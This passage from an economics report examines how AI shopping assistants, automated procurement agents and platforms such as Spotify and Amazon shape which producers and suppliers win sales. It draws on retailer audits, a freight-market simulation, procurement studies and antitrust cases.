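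People also kept browsing once they reached the store. The chance that they viewed a product not named in the assistant's answer rose from 1.4% to between 2.6% and 3.5%. An assistant's recommendation for one watch can bring attention to the watches displayed beside it, unlike an agent that completes the purchase itself.

Neither study observed purchases. The second included only large retailers, so it could not see whether people also found their way to small ones.

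### Large chains come first

Assistants recommend shops as well as products. In an audit of 460,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI products, large chains received 52% of the top recommendations and smaller retailers 20%. Vaer AI carried out the audit with Lightspeed Commerce, whose chief executive describes it in the *Fortune* article *Lightspeed Commerce CEO* (Dasilva, 2026). Lightspeed sells software to independent retailers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Scrunch AI does in the panel studies.

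Large and small retailers each supplied about 38% of the sources that the assistants cited in their answers. In one example, a shopper wanted office supplies in New York, and three of ChatGPT's six sources were small local shops, but it recommended the chain Staples first. Large chains had an advantage at an earlier stage. When ChatGPT included retailers' names in its own web searches, 97% of them were large or mid-sized chains.

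The gap was widest when the shopper knew exactly what to buy:

| Type of request | Top recommendations to large retailers | Top recommendations to smaller retailers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General browsing | About 40% | About 30% |
| A specific branded product | About 60% | About 10% |

Dasilva interprets these results as a threat to independent shops, which they may be. But the article gives no comparison with the shops people would have chosen through a search engine or on their own. If large chains would have made 70% of those sales anyway, an assistant that recommended them 52% of the time would be helping their smaller rivals. A chain may also be more likely to stock a particular branded product, or to sell it for less.

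Adding the word "independent" to the request more than doubled the share of small and local retailers among the recommendations. Large national chains' share of the retail sources fell from about 44% to as little as 9%. This fits the laboratory finding that agents follow clear instructions well. The effect on the market depends on how many shoppers add the word. If it raised small retailers' share from 20% to 40%, and one shopper in ten used it, their overall share would rise to only 22%. In a survey by Lightspeed, 33% of consumers said that AI should prioritize small or local businesses, but they may not think of this when they shop.

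Concentration among shops also differs from concentration among products. EMARKETER reports that 50.9% of people who shop with AI completed their most recent AI-researched purchase on Amazon. A small manufacturer that sells through Amazon could gain from this while a small shop that stocks the same product loses. The manufacturer would then depend more on Amazon.

### Can a detailed request find an obscure product?

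Some people in the industry expect assistants to help little-known products. A shopper can describe a need in a full sentence, and the assistant can look for the product that fits it best, even if few people have bought it. EMARKETER states that every AI recommendation is a forced comparison, and that the better-documented product tends to win regardless of how well known it is.

The most direct evidence comes from Recomaze (2026), a company with a commercial interest in how AI presents online shops. It gave Gemini six shopping requests for each of 9,720 online stores, matched to the kind of product the store sold. It counted each of the 58,320 answers as a win if Gemini recommended the store. The stores that did best were mostly brands with a single kind of product, such as drum lessons, wine preservation or gear for walking with a weighted backpack. The Next Web's *AI is choosing which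 online stores you see* reports the study's conclusion that AI discovery is a "long-tail game" in which small stores are not automatically shut out.

Most of the stores, however, did not appear at all, including about 74% of those selling home goods, 67% of clothing stores and 52% of food and drink stores. How clothes and furniture look matters a great deal, and an assistant that works mainly with text may fall back on big general retailers when it cannot judge this.

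The method also favours specialists. A store that sells only wine preservation systems is tested on requests for those systems, which few other stores sell, while a store that sells dining chairs faces thousands of rivals. The results show that a specialist can win when someone asks for its speciality, but not how often people ask for it. As The Next Web notes, the study also scanned each store only once, used software to write the requests and tested only Gemini.

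Other evidence supports parts of the argument. In trials that Fang and colleagues report, shoppers searching in Arabic, Japanese or Polish bought more when AI interpreted their searches, and they looked at slightly fewer products before buying. People also seem to be giving more detail when they search. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites data in which searches of six to nine words were growing fastest. Because people search for the exact product an assistant names, a maker that doesn't advertise could gain customers from a single good match.

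An assistant may still filter out obscure products before it compares them. EMARKETER describes research by marketing firms that found Amazon's shopping agent recommended only products with a bestseller rank in the top 15,000, a rating of at least 4.6 stars and many reviews. Good documentation helped only products that met these requirements. Such requirements would exclude a newly launched product even if it matched the request perfectly. The agent recommended eight items per search on average, which left room for variety among the products that qualified.

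Customers can also narrow the choice themselves. In another survey that EMARKETER cites, nearly one in three consumers had told an AI assistant to favour certain brands. This helps established companies, because people can only name brands they already know, but it could also help a small brand keep its loyal customers.

The argument that AI assistants help obscure products is therefore plausible but only partly tested. A better test would record real requests, including vague ones, and compare the sales that follow with those from an ordinary search engine.

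### Small websites lose visits

Shoppers have long discovered unusual products through review sites, hobby blogs and small publications, many of which depend on advertising. These sites are also producers with costs to cover. If an assistant answers a shopper's question directly, fewer people may visit them.

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 American households that started using language models between December 2022 and December 2023, comparing those that had already started with those that would start later. UCLA Anderson Review reports that use of ordinary search engines hardly changed for about 20 weeks and then fell by 21.7%. It also reports that visits to the 500 most popular websites did not fall significantly, but traffic to the smallest sites fell by 41.8%.

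The "smallest" sites are the roughly 4.5 million that together made up the bottom quarter of all traffic. Seven sites made up the top quarter. If nothing else changed, a 41.8% fall in traffic to the bottom quarter would raise those seven sites' share from 25% to only 28%. A measure of concentration would therefore change only modestly, even though the average small site lost more than two fifths of its visits from these users.

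Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Beyond Search*. They tracked 4,394 people who began using language models between August 2023 and January 2024, and found that these people visited more distinct websites afterwards. They also recorded the browsing of a separate group of 308 people in detail from May 2025, and measured how concentrated website visits were in the five minutes after each query. The concentration index (HHI) was 0.639 after a question to a language model and 0.644 after a web search by the same users.

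That difference is very small, and over whole browsing sessions it is slightly reversed (0.634 and 0.630). According to the body of the paper, language models spread people over a wider range of sites, but the figures fit the abstract's more cautious claim that the resulting traffic is no more concentrated than traffic from search. The measure appears to describe the diversity of each person's browsing rather than the group's, since an HHI of 0.64 for the whole group would mean that one site received most of the traffic.

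The two studies can both be right about small sites. Someone who reads ten pages a week on one hobby blog might, after adopting a chatbot, read one page a week on each of four blogs. The number of different sites would rise from one to four, while visits to small sites would fall from ten to four. Gholami and colleagues followed people for only 12 weeks after they adopted a language model, whereas the fall in searches that Padilla and colleagues found began around week 20. People may also start using a chatbot when they take on a complicated task that would have led them to more websites anyway.

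Neither study shows that online shops lost visitors. Padilla and colleagues found no change in visits to retail sites, which they left out of their traffic counts. Their data come from a time when chatbots gave almost no links. Later assistants link to sources, which could return some visitors to small sites, though Padilla and colleagues expect the links to favour a limited number of sites.

Some early reports describe businesses closing. UCLA Anderson Review notes that the travel blog The Planet D lost half its traffic in 2024, soon after Google began showing AI summaries above its search results. At least three of the businesses that Google invited to a meeting for website creators in October 2024 have since shut down. Some small sites close every year, and these examples include no comparison group, so they cannot show how many closures AI has caused.

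## Automated procurement by firms

Few shoppers let AI place orders for them, but some large companies already let it agree terms with their suppliers. Walmart uses it to negotiate the restocking of low-margin, frequently bought products without a person's approval, according to MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that Boeing and BP also use software to manage supplier negotiations.

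Procurement software can find suppliers, score their bids, negotiate with them and reorder goods as stock runs low. *Flowr* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that restocks supermarkets. One agent tracks stock and another forecasts demand. An ordering agent then calculates how much to buy, taking account of delivery times and minimum orders, and chooses suppliers on price, past quality and punctuality. A person reviews the orders. A new supplier has no record of quality or punctuality, so such a system could have a cold-start problem. There seems to be no study of whether automated ordering changes how many suppliers a supermarket uses, or whether the suppliers it drops survive.

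Unlike shoppers, firms order the same things repeatedly, often under long contracts, and their suppliers can run out of trucks, workers or factory time. A failed delivery can cost far more than the goods are worth. In an interview reported by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, the head of Lio, which makes purchasing agents, said that one part arriving two weeks late can cost a large project hundreds of millions of dollars. CNews' *Бизнес использует ИИ в закупках, но не готов доверить ему выбор поставщиков* (2026) reports that more than 75% of companies in a Russian survey were not considering letting AI handle the whole purchasing process, and such risks may help explain why.

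### Fifty shippers and twenty carriers

Limited capacity could stop AI buyers from all using the same supplier. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, tested this by simulating a freight market in which 50 shippers (companies with goods to send) hire from among 20 carriers (trucking firms) every day for 30 days. A language model chooses for each shipper (in the main runs, GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model). The model receives each carrier's price, customer rating, daily capacity and specialist-skill score, along with a priority such as low cost or reliability.

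Each shipper ranks three carriers. The platform offers the load to the first choice, then to the second if the first is full, and then to the third. Real shippers use the same procedure, called waterfall tendering. If all three carriers are full, nobody takes the load and the shipper bears the cost of the delay. Together, the shippers send about 800 tons a day, and the carriers can move 1,040, an average of 52 each.

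On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices. The most popular one alone received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the same carrier most often when given the same set. In one set, that carrier was the cheapest of the highly reliable established firms.

By the end of the month, the top three's share had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% when shippers chose at random. The 42% figure comes from a running record of first choices that gives less weight to older ones. Five more runs raised the average to 46%.

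### Why demand spread out

If 37 shippers choose the same carrier, they ask it to move about 590 tons, but even the largest carrier can take only 70 tons. The chosen carrier has to reject most of the loads, which then go to the shippers' second and third choices.

Each carrier also changes its price daily. It compares the tons that shippers asked it to move with its capacity, and changes its price by a tenth of the percentage gap. A carrier that can move 60 tons raises its price by 90% if it gets requests for 600 tons, and cuts it by 5% if it gets requests for only 30. In one run, the favourite's price reached the allowed maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%.

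Some of the displaced shippers tried cheap carriers with few or no ratings. One was good enough to earn a positive review for 90% of its deliveries, but it started with a rating of only 0.25 out of 1, based on four reviews. It carried 81 loads during the month and finished with a rating of 0.84. The same unlucky start might have shut it out of Fleder and Hosanagar's two-product market, where either product can always meet all the demand.

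Ezaki and colleagues separated the effects of capacity and price by slowing price adjustment to a fifth of its normal speed. The original favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended with a similar share of first choices. Carriers that had started without ratings still carried 160 loads, compared with 196 at the normal speed. Capacity limits therefore caused most of the spread of loads across carriers, while prices determined how quickly it happened.

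Shippers paid for this through the average price, which rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per ton and unit of distance, while a delivered load was worth 1.2 to them. Their surplus, what deliveries are worth to them minus what they pay, fell by half.

The language models still did much better than a fixed scoring formula. When all shippers ranked the 20 carriers with the same formula, shippers found carriers for only 23% of loads. If everyone picks the same three carriers, those carriers can move only about 156 of the 800 tons. When their prices rise, the shippers presumably all move to the next three together. Real firms would weight price and quality differently, but the result suggests that ordinary bid-scoring software could cause at least as much crowding as AI agents.

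### Showing which carriers have room

Ezaki and colleagues then tested four changes to the market.

| Change | Share of the top three carriers at the end |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46% |
| Show each carrier's remaining capacity | 29% |
| Mix models from three companies | 41% |
| Keep the list of carriers in a fixed order | 42% |
| Show how popular each carrier is | 44% |

Showing remaining capacity was the only change that had a clear effect. The platform updated the figures during the day, so shippers could avoid full carriers from the start. The HHI of first-day requests was 0.11, compared with 0.31 when shippers couldn't see remaining capacity. Shippers found a carrier for almost every load, and the shippers' surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.41.

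The benefit to carriers was less clear. Ezaki and colleagues say that shippers did not gain at the carriers' expense, because the combined surplus of both sides rose from 0.63 to 0.76. But the shippers' surplus rose by 0.22, more than the combined rise of 0.13. If the two averages weight loads in the same way, the carriers' surplus must have fallen from 0.44 to 0.35. That makes sense, since the work reached more carriers and popular ones no longer attracted the crowds that had driven up their prices.

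Ezaki and colleagues' figures cast doubt, at least for concentration, on their conclusion that what a platform shows matters more than which model shippers use. When all 50 shippers used the same model, the top three received 43% of first choices with GPT, 51% with Gemini and no more than 31% with Claude. Moving every shipper from GPT to Claude would therefore have reduced concentration about as much as showing capacity did. The three figures average about 41%, the same as in the mixed market, so mixing models seems to have averaged their tendencies without making demand more diverse.

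Shorter lists also reduced concentration. With GPT, the top three carriers' final share stayed between 26% and 31% when each shipper saw ten or fewer randomly chosen carriers. Much of this reduction is arithmetic, because a shipper who sees three of the 20 carriers has a 15% chance of seeing the favourite. Shippers also had a larger surplus with shorter lists.

### When the favourite cannot fill up

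If the favourite could have carried all 800 tons, no shipper would have needed a second choice. Its price would have fallen because it would still have had spare capacity. Software is similar, since a supplier can sell another copy at almost no cost.

AI agents are starting to buy software. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reports that companies can give agents a budget and rules for choosing products on Amazon's cloud marketplace. *BiasBusters* (2025), an Oxford study, tested how seven models chose between online tools that did the same job. The models either kept choosing one provider or favoured those near the top of the list. Small changes to a tool's description could shift their choices, and repeated exposure to one provider during training strengthened the preference for it. The models were choosing tools to complete a task, not signing contracts,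 but a software-buying agent with similar biases could send all its orders to one supplier.

The freight simulation also made it safe to try a new carrier, because reliability affected a carrier's reviews but never whether the goods arrived. A factory that could lose millions of dollars from one late part would be much more cautious, so new suppliers would probably get less work from it than new carriers got in the simulation.

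The shippers were unusually alike. All 50 had the same prompt apart from their priority and shipment details, and all used small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash). Ezaki and colleagues therefore treat the first day's crowding as a worst case. Firms that design their own agents might crowd less onto one carrier, though how much less is unknown.

The simulated carriers could not go out of business. In one run that stayed concentrated, four of the 20 were nobody's first choice in the final week. They might still have carried some loads as second or third choices, but a real firm with so few orders could have sold its trucks. The remaining carriers would then have faced less competition, and more loads might have gone undelivered.

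### Public contracts after tenders went online

There is more field evidence on purchasing by governments than by private firms, because governments have moved much of their purchasing online and often publish the names of winning bidders. The systems in the studies below mostly put documents and bids online, so the studies can show what happens when more firms can reach a buyer, but not how an AI agent would choose among those firms.

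*Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel et al., 2016) studies road building in India and public works in Indonesia. Paper tendering gave local officials many ways to exclude outside firms, such as withholding documents or refusing bids. An earlier version of the study (Lewis-Faupel et al., 2014) examines 190 road contracts in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. For 95% of them, officials evaluated only one firm's price, because no other firm had bid or because officials had disqualified the others.

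States and provinces moved procurement online at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in those that had switched with those still using paper. In India, the share of contracts won by firms from the same district fell by 11 percentage points, from 58%. In Indonesia, the share of consulting contracts won by firms from the same province fell by 23 points, from 65%, though this estimate is less certain. The share for construction contracts there showed no clear change, perhaps because moving heavy equipment between provinces is expensive.

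More outside firms won contracts, but this did not mean more new firms, and the average number of bids did not rise in either country. In Indonesian consulting, the share of contracts won by firms that had already won one in 2004 rose by 41 percentage points, though the margin of error is wide (about 6 to 77 points). Neither Indian roads nor Indonesian construction showed a clear change in this share. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues suggest that online tendering helps distant firms find out about contracts and may favour firms with a documented record of success.

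Easier access to tenders can widen the choice in each district while narrowing the market as a whole. Suppose ten districts each award one contract a year, and a different local firm wins each one. After tendering moves online, the five best firms keep their own contracts and each win one from a neighbouring district. Half of the contracts now go to outsiders, but only five firms have any work, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

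The quality of the work improved, but prices did not fall detectably. Completed Indian roads were 12 percentage points more likely to pass their first inspection, and Indonesian construction projects were 16 percentage points less likely to finish late. Many of the local firms that lost contracts may have been worse at the job, so the better work may have justified some loss of variety.

IGC's *Digital Bangladesh* estimates that online tendering cut prices in Bangladesh by about 12% to 13.5% relative to official cost estimates. But large contractors still dominate. In *E-GP in Bangladesh* (2025), Transparency International Bangladesh analysed records from 2012 to 2024 and found that the top 5% of contractors won 61% of contract value in the ten largest-spending ministries, and that their share had risen in most ministries. It blames political influence and joint ventures, which let the largest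 contractors control big projects together. It did not compare these figures with paper tendering, so concentration might have risen just as much without the software.

A change of buyer can also replace the leading suppliers, much as the update to Gemini did in the mock shop. After a new mayor took office in Chattogram, all ten top contractors changed.

### Bargaining with small suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had standard contracts that nobody had negotiated, because a human buyer's time would have cost more than it saved. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) describes what happened when the company gave this job to a chatbot made by Pactum. (One of the article's authors worked for Walmart and revived the project.)

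Walmart first tried the chatbot in Canada in 2021, with 89 suppliers of goods and services such as shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreements with 64% of them, saving Walmart an average of 1.5% and giving it an average of 35 days to pay. In return, suppliers could get 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended a contract, which it could previously do immediately. After Walmart extended the system to three more countries, the chatbot reached agreements with 68% of suppliers and saved 3%.

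A 3% saving for Walmart can matter a great deal to a small supplier. Suppose a firm sells Walmart $1 million of goods a year and makes $50,000 in profit. If it cuts its prices by 3% and sells the same amount, its profit falls to $20,000. But 90 days' notice gives the firm time to find another customer, which might be worth more to it than the discount.

Suppliers seem to have liked the chatbot. Among those that reached a deal in the trial, 83% found it easy to use, and Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that about 75% of suppliers preferred it to a human negotiator. But the sample was favourable because Walmart's buyers nominated suppliers they thought would welcome a negotiation. The company also included only suppliers it had already approved, so the trial doesn't show whether automation helps new suppliers win contracts.

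Automated bargaining can also extend to sales that buyers rarely negotiated before. Lio's chief executive says that, before agents, large companies rarely haggled over purchases below $50,000, so a start-up could send a bill for $40,000 and expect them to pay it in full. Lio's software now negotiates such bills. This is a sales pitch, but it is plausible, because a buyer can seek a discount on even the smallest order once bargaining costs almost nothing. Small suppliers have the most to lose because small orders make up more of their income.

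How hard a chatbot bargains depends partly on its instructions. In the experiments in *Brave new procurement deals*, students and professional negotiators played suppliers and bargained with a ChatGPT-based buyer. A competitive chatbot got larger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one, but suppliers trusted the collaborative one more and were more willing to deal with it again. A firm that reorders every month could lose more from a damaged relationship than it gains from one discount.

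Suppliers also change their prices when they know that software is buying. *AI and Procurement* reports a field experiment by Cui, Li and Zhang on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform. Suppliers quoted higher prices to chatbots than to human buyers, but lowered their quotes to chatbots when the buyer indicated that a smart system would recommend a supplier. They apparently expected less pressure on price from a chatbot that only asked for quotes than from a person, but more when software would also compare their offers.

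### Winning a contract and staying in business

None of these studies tracks which suppliers close. The Indian and Indonesian data record who won contracts, not what happened to the firms that lost them. The article about Walmart reports savings and agreements but gives no figures for suppliers' profits or closures.

The missing evidence matters because winning a contract can help a firm survive. *Procuring Survival* (Cappelletti, Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2024) compares Italian firms that narrowly won public contracts with firms that narrowly lost. Close bidders are probably similar in other ways, so the contract is the most likely reason for later differences. The winners were more likely to stay in business, and the advantage lasted longer than the contract. In an early version of the study, Cappelletti and Giuffrida (2021) estimated that the winners' survival rate was 70% higher than the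 losers' after three years.

The winners in the Italian study did not become more productive, and they came to rely more on public customers for income. Some would therefore be vulnerable if a new purchasing system favored other suppliers. Software that changes who wins contracts probably also changes who survives, but the study did not test automation. Researchers could use the same method on suppliers that an AI buyer narrowly accepts or rejects, if companies would share their agents' scores.

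## How far producers depend on the intermediary

A producer can come to rely on a marketplace, a music service or an AI assistant, just as the Italian firms that won public contracts came to rely on public customers. Four things show how independent a producer is: the share of its sales that goes through one intermediary, its freedom to set prices and design products, its direct contact with customers, and its ability to withstand a fall in its ranking.

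Suppose two furniture makers each have $100,000 in revenue and need $80,000 to continue. One makes 90% of its sales through a single marketplace, so it closes if a ranking change cuts those sales by more than about 22% ($20,000 out of $90,000). The other makes 30% of its sales there and could lose two thirds of them without closing. In general, the largest fraction of its gateway sales that a producer can lose and still survive is (*R* − *T*)/(*sR*), where *R* is its revenue, *T* its viability threshold and *s* the gateway's share of its sales.

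Direct contact with customers raises that limit. If the first maker can persuade a third of the buyers it loses to order from its own website, it can survive a fall of 33% instead of 22%. But it might never have found enough customers without a marketplace, so heavy reliance on one doesn't prove harm.

### What a place on a playlist is worth

Spotify controls most of the influential playlists on its service. In December 2017, it ran the 25 most-followed playlists (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2020, *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*). Among the top 1,000 playlists, those curated by Spotify's staff had more than three quarters of the followers, while those run by the three major record companies had less than 7%.

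Aguiar and Waldfogel measured how Spotify's playlists affect streams by tracking songs as they were added and removed. On 5 October 2017, Spotify added Kane Brown's "What Ifs" to Today's Top Hits, its most-followed playlist, and the song's daily US streams rose by roughly 100,000. When Spotify removed the song four weeks later, its daily streams fell by about the same amount.

Across all the songs Aguiar and Waldfogel studied, a place on Today's Top Hits added 19.4 million streams over an average stay of about 74 days. That was almost a quarter of the streams that songs on the list typically received, and was worth about $77,000 in payments from Spotify. Editors tend to pick songs that are already rising, which could inflate the estimate, but Aguiar and Waldfogel compared streams only a few days apart, and songs lost nearly as many streams on leaving the list as they had gained on joining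 it.

New Music Friday is a weekly list of new releases. Because new songs have no earlier streams to compare, Aguiar and Waldfogel used differences between countries. Songs ranked first on the list were over 80 percentage points more likely to reach a country's top 200 than songs ranked 50th. When they compared the same song in countries that ranked it differently, the gap shrank to just under 50 points. Editors therefore created much of the raw gap by giving the best positions to songs that would have done well anyway.

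First place on the American list added about 14 million streams, compared with 2.1 million for fifth place, and positions 11 to 30 made little difference. The effects lasted at least 100 days, although songs stay on the list for only a week. The results were similar for new artists, so an editor's decision can affect an artist's career early on.

These figures are from 2017 and cover only streams that put a song in a daily top 200. They measure the chosen songs' gains but not other songs' losses. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024), in *Platform Power Struggle*, studied a much larger set of 3,267 new-music playlists and estimated that these playlists accounted for 16% of top-200 streams at the start of 2020, up from 12% in 2017.

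### Who gains from Spotify's choices

Spotify used some of this power to help smaller producers. As it added playlists, it tried out more songs from independent labels and promoted the ones that did well. Aguiar and colleagues found that independent music's share of new-music promotion, weighted by playlist followers, rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020.

Spotify may even have promoted independent songs more than their popularity justified. If editors rank two groups of songs equally high and one group then gets fewer streams, the editors probably favoured that group. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel used a test of this kind and found that Spotify's 2017 New Music Friday rankings favoured independent labels.

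*Independent music squashed out of streaming playlists and revenue* (2021), a paper from the University of East Anglia, reached the opposite conclusion, that independent artists get less than their fair share of places on the most popular playlists. The type of playlist may explain some of the disagreement. In the 2017 data, major-label songs from the United States gained most from Spotify's global lists, while independent music did better on New Music Friday.

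Spotify also had a financial reason to promote independent music. Luis Aguiar told the University of Zurich that songs from the major labels generally cost Spotify more, because those labels can negotiate higher royalties. If independent labels gain because their music costs less, they could lose that advantage by asking for better terms.

The majors can ask for more because a streaming service needs their catalogues. Spotify would lose many subscribers if Universal withdrew its music, but almost none if one independent musician left. Two producers that make the same share of their sales on Spotify can therefore have very different bargaining power. Even the majors are somewhat exposed, though, since Aguiar and colleagues describe an experiment in which the radio service Pandora steered listeners away from each major label in turn without a significant negative reaction.

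### Lower royalties in exchange for promotion

Discovery Mode lets musicians and labels trade royalties for promotion. They choose songs to prioritise, and Spotify becomes more likely to recommend those songs in Radio, Autoplay and its personalised Mixes. There is no upfront cost. Instead, Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from the chosen songs' streams in those parts of the service, as the music distributor LANDR explains in *What is Spotify's Discovery Mode?*

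The commission applies to every stream there, including those the song would have had anyway. A song that would otherwise have had 1,000 streams there needs about 1,430 to earn the same royalties, or 43% more. It needs fewer if new listeners also play the musician's songs elsewhere on Spotify, where there is no commission.

Spotify (2021) told Congress in a letter that its pilot had increased participating artists' listeners by over 40% on average, and that labels had earned more. Results varied between songs; of the 33 tracks one artist entered, 14 did very well and the rest had neutral or negative results. These are the company's own figures, and it does not explain in the letter how it estimated what would have happened without the programme.

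The House Judiciary Committee (2021) warned that Discovery Mode could start a "race to the bottom" in which musicians feel compelled to accept lower royalties. Suppose ten equally appealing songs compete for 1,000 recommended plays, each play is worth one unit of royalties, and joining Discovery Mode makes a song 2.25 times as likely to be chosen.

| Songs that join | Earnings of each song that joins | Earnings of each song that stays out |
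| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 100 |
| One | 140 | 89 |
| Nine | 74 | 47 |
| All ten | 70 | – |

Each song earns more by joining, whatever the others do, but if they all join, each gets the same 100 plays as before and earns 30% less. Spotify rejected the warning, arguing that competition open to everyone is healthier than promotion reserved for artists with large budgets. The loss would be smaller than in this example if better recommendations led people to listen more overall. The pilot results don't show what would happen if every song joined, because participants were competing with many songs outside the programme.

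Spotify's promotional page, *Discovery Mode*, presents the tool as open to artists at any stage of their career, but the eligibility rules exclude the least-known musicians. According to the distributor Proton, Spotify requires an artist to have at least 25,000 monthly listeners. The song must have been out for 30 days and have at least 1,000 plays in the past year.

Those who qualify for Spotify's Discovery Mode have little control over its terms. Under the *Discovery Mode Self-Serve Terms and Conditions*, Spotify sets the fee, guarantees no extra streams and can end the programme at any time. Some musicians may have joined without choosing to, because the distributor InterSpace enrols eligible releases unless the artist opts out.

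Listeners and regulators have raised a separate concern about disclosure. In November 2025, a subscriber sued Spotify, calling Discovery Mode "modern payola", a reference to the old practice of paying radio stations for airplay. On 30 April 2026, a federal judge sent the case to arbitration and dismissed the class claims, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*. The judge based the ruling on Spotify's terms of use, so it does not show whether the accusation is true. The law firm Benesch reports that Texas also began investigating Spotify and four other music services in April 2026 over alleged payola.

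### Amazon and prices on other websites

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, the company chooses one as the featured offer, the one a shopper buys by pressing the main purchase button. Sellers call the panel with that button the Buy Box. In a lawsuit filed in September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon uses the panel to discourage sellers from charging less elsewhere.

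According to the FTC's latest filings, which Rhodes (2026) describes in *Price Fixing*, Amazon's contracts banned sellers from offering discounts on other sites until 2019. The FTC also says that since 2015 Amazon has removed a seller's offer from the Buy Box if it finds a lower price elsewhere. Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust.

If the FTC is right, the rule limits sellers' freedom over prices even on their own websites. Suppose a seller charges $100 for a lamp on Amazon and pays $30 in fees. Selling through its own site costs only $10, so it could charge $80 there and still keep $70. But if it loses the Buy Box because of the lower price, and with it 800 of its 1,000 yearly sales on Amazon, it needs 800 extra sales on its own site to make up the loss. A small seller would probably charge $100 in both places. Shoppers would save nothing by leaving Amazon, and the seller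 would remain dependent on it.

The FTC and the states that joined the suit claim that Amazon's rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. No court has ruled on that claim. A judge in Seattle is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether to keep that date. A California judge has said that a January start is unrealistic for a separate trial there.

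Two other American cases are also unresolved:

- In a suit about Amazon's pricing policies for its vendors, shoppers claim that they paid more on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces as a result. A judge has allowed part of it to proceed as a class action, according to Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*.
- The FTC and 22 states allege that Amazon overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion by manipulating how it set advertising prices, as Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* reports.

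Advertising can make sellers more dependent on Amazon, because a seller that loses its place in the ordinary results may have to buy one. In *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026), sellers said that Amazon's fees and policies had become worse since the FTC sued. These sellers have a stake in the dispute, and their testimony does not show how many could survive without Amazon.

Amazon also sells goods itself, so it could favour its own offers over those of independent sellers. In December 2022, the European Commission closed two investigations after Amazon agreed to treat sellers equally when choosing the featured offer and to stop using their private data in its own retail business. The Commission did not find that Amazon had broken the law.

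### Selling through an AI assistant

AI assistants could become another intermediary that producers depend on. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged sellers a fee on each sale but left payment processing and delivery to them. OpenAI said that offering this checkout would not move a product up the results, but that it could affect which shop ChatGPT selected when several sold the same product. A shop that refused the fee might therefore lose sales to a rival with identical goods.

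Established retailers are already adapting. *The next customer brands need to win over isn't human* (Weinbren, 2026) reports that JD Sports lets American shoppers buy in one click through ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. It also cites a survey in which 47% of executives at consumer products companies thought that influencing AI recommendations would be essential within five years, but only 20% thought they could do it now. Current dependence is still low. At the British retailer Very Group, AI search brings in less than 2% of traffic.

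If companies sell influence over their assistants' recommendations, they may face the same disclosure questions as Spotify. Benesch expects regulators to look beyond music and warns that they may treat undisclosed payments as deceptive wherever a company sells visibility.

Sellers also have to make their products easy for software to find and compare. The prototype in Ghose Chowdhury (2026), *Agentic Share-of-Search*, illustrates the work involved. It is designed to ask four AI services 50 to 100 shopping questions three times each, collecting 600 to 1,200 answers a week for one product category. It then compares rival products on features such as price, title, images, reviews and machine-readable data, and suggests what to change.

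A seller may not learn what to fix, even with a tool that suggests which features to improve. Ghose Chowdhury tested one such tool in 100 trials with simulated AI answers, artificially worsening one of 14 features in each, and it identified the right feature in 39. The tool's suggestions rest on correlations, so improving the feature it names might not bring more recommendations.

This work costs about the same for a small shop as for a large one. If it costs $6,000 a year, a business with $6 million in sales spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with $60,000 spends 10%. A seller that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales would need another $30,000 in sales to cover the cost. The seller may also have to repeat the work, since rewritten titles and model updates can shift an agent's choices.

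A business also has to check whether models recognise its different names. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given its full name, but in 53% when given its X handle. They warn that impostors could exploit such gaps by using names that resemble a trusted brand's.

### Could agents free producers from a marketplace?

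An agent that searches every shop could make producers less dependent on any one shop. It could find the lamp for $80 on the maker's own site, even if the customer had never heard of the maker. If agents brought more than 800 such sales, the seller in the earlier example could do without the Buy Box. The seller would also deal with those customers directly, if the agent passed on their contact details.

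Fredrik Kridahl, who runs an AI search consultancy, told Weinbren that AI "doesn't care about how big your company is". He pointed to research in which 31% of the web addresses that AI cited ranked outside the top 100 in ordinary search engines. But a cited company may not be recommended or make a sale, as the small shops in the Lightspeed audit found.

Shopping agents would also need permission to use online marketplaces. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Marketplaces have legitimate reasons to control automated visitors, such as preventing fraud. But if large marketplaces could admit only their own agents, shoppers would find it harder to compare marketplace prices with those on independent sites.

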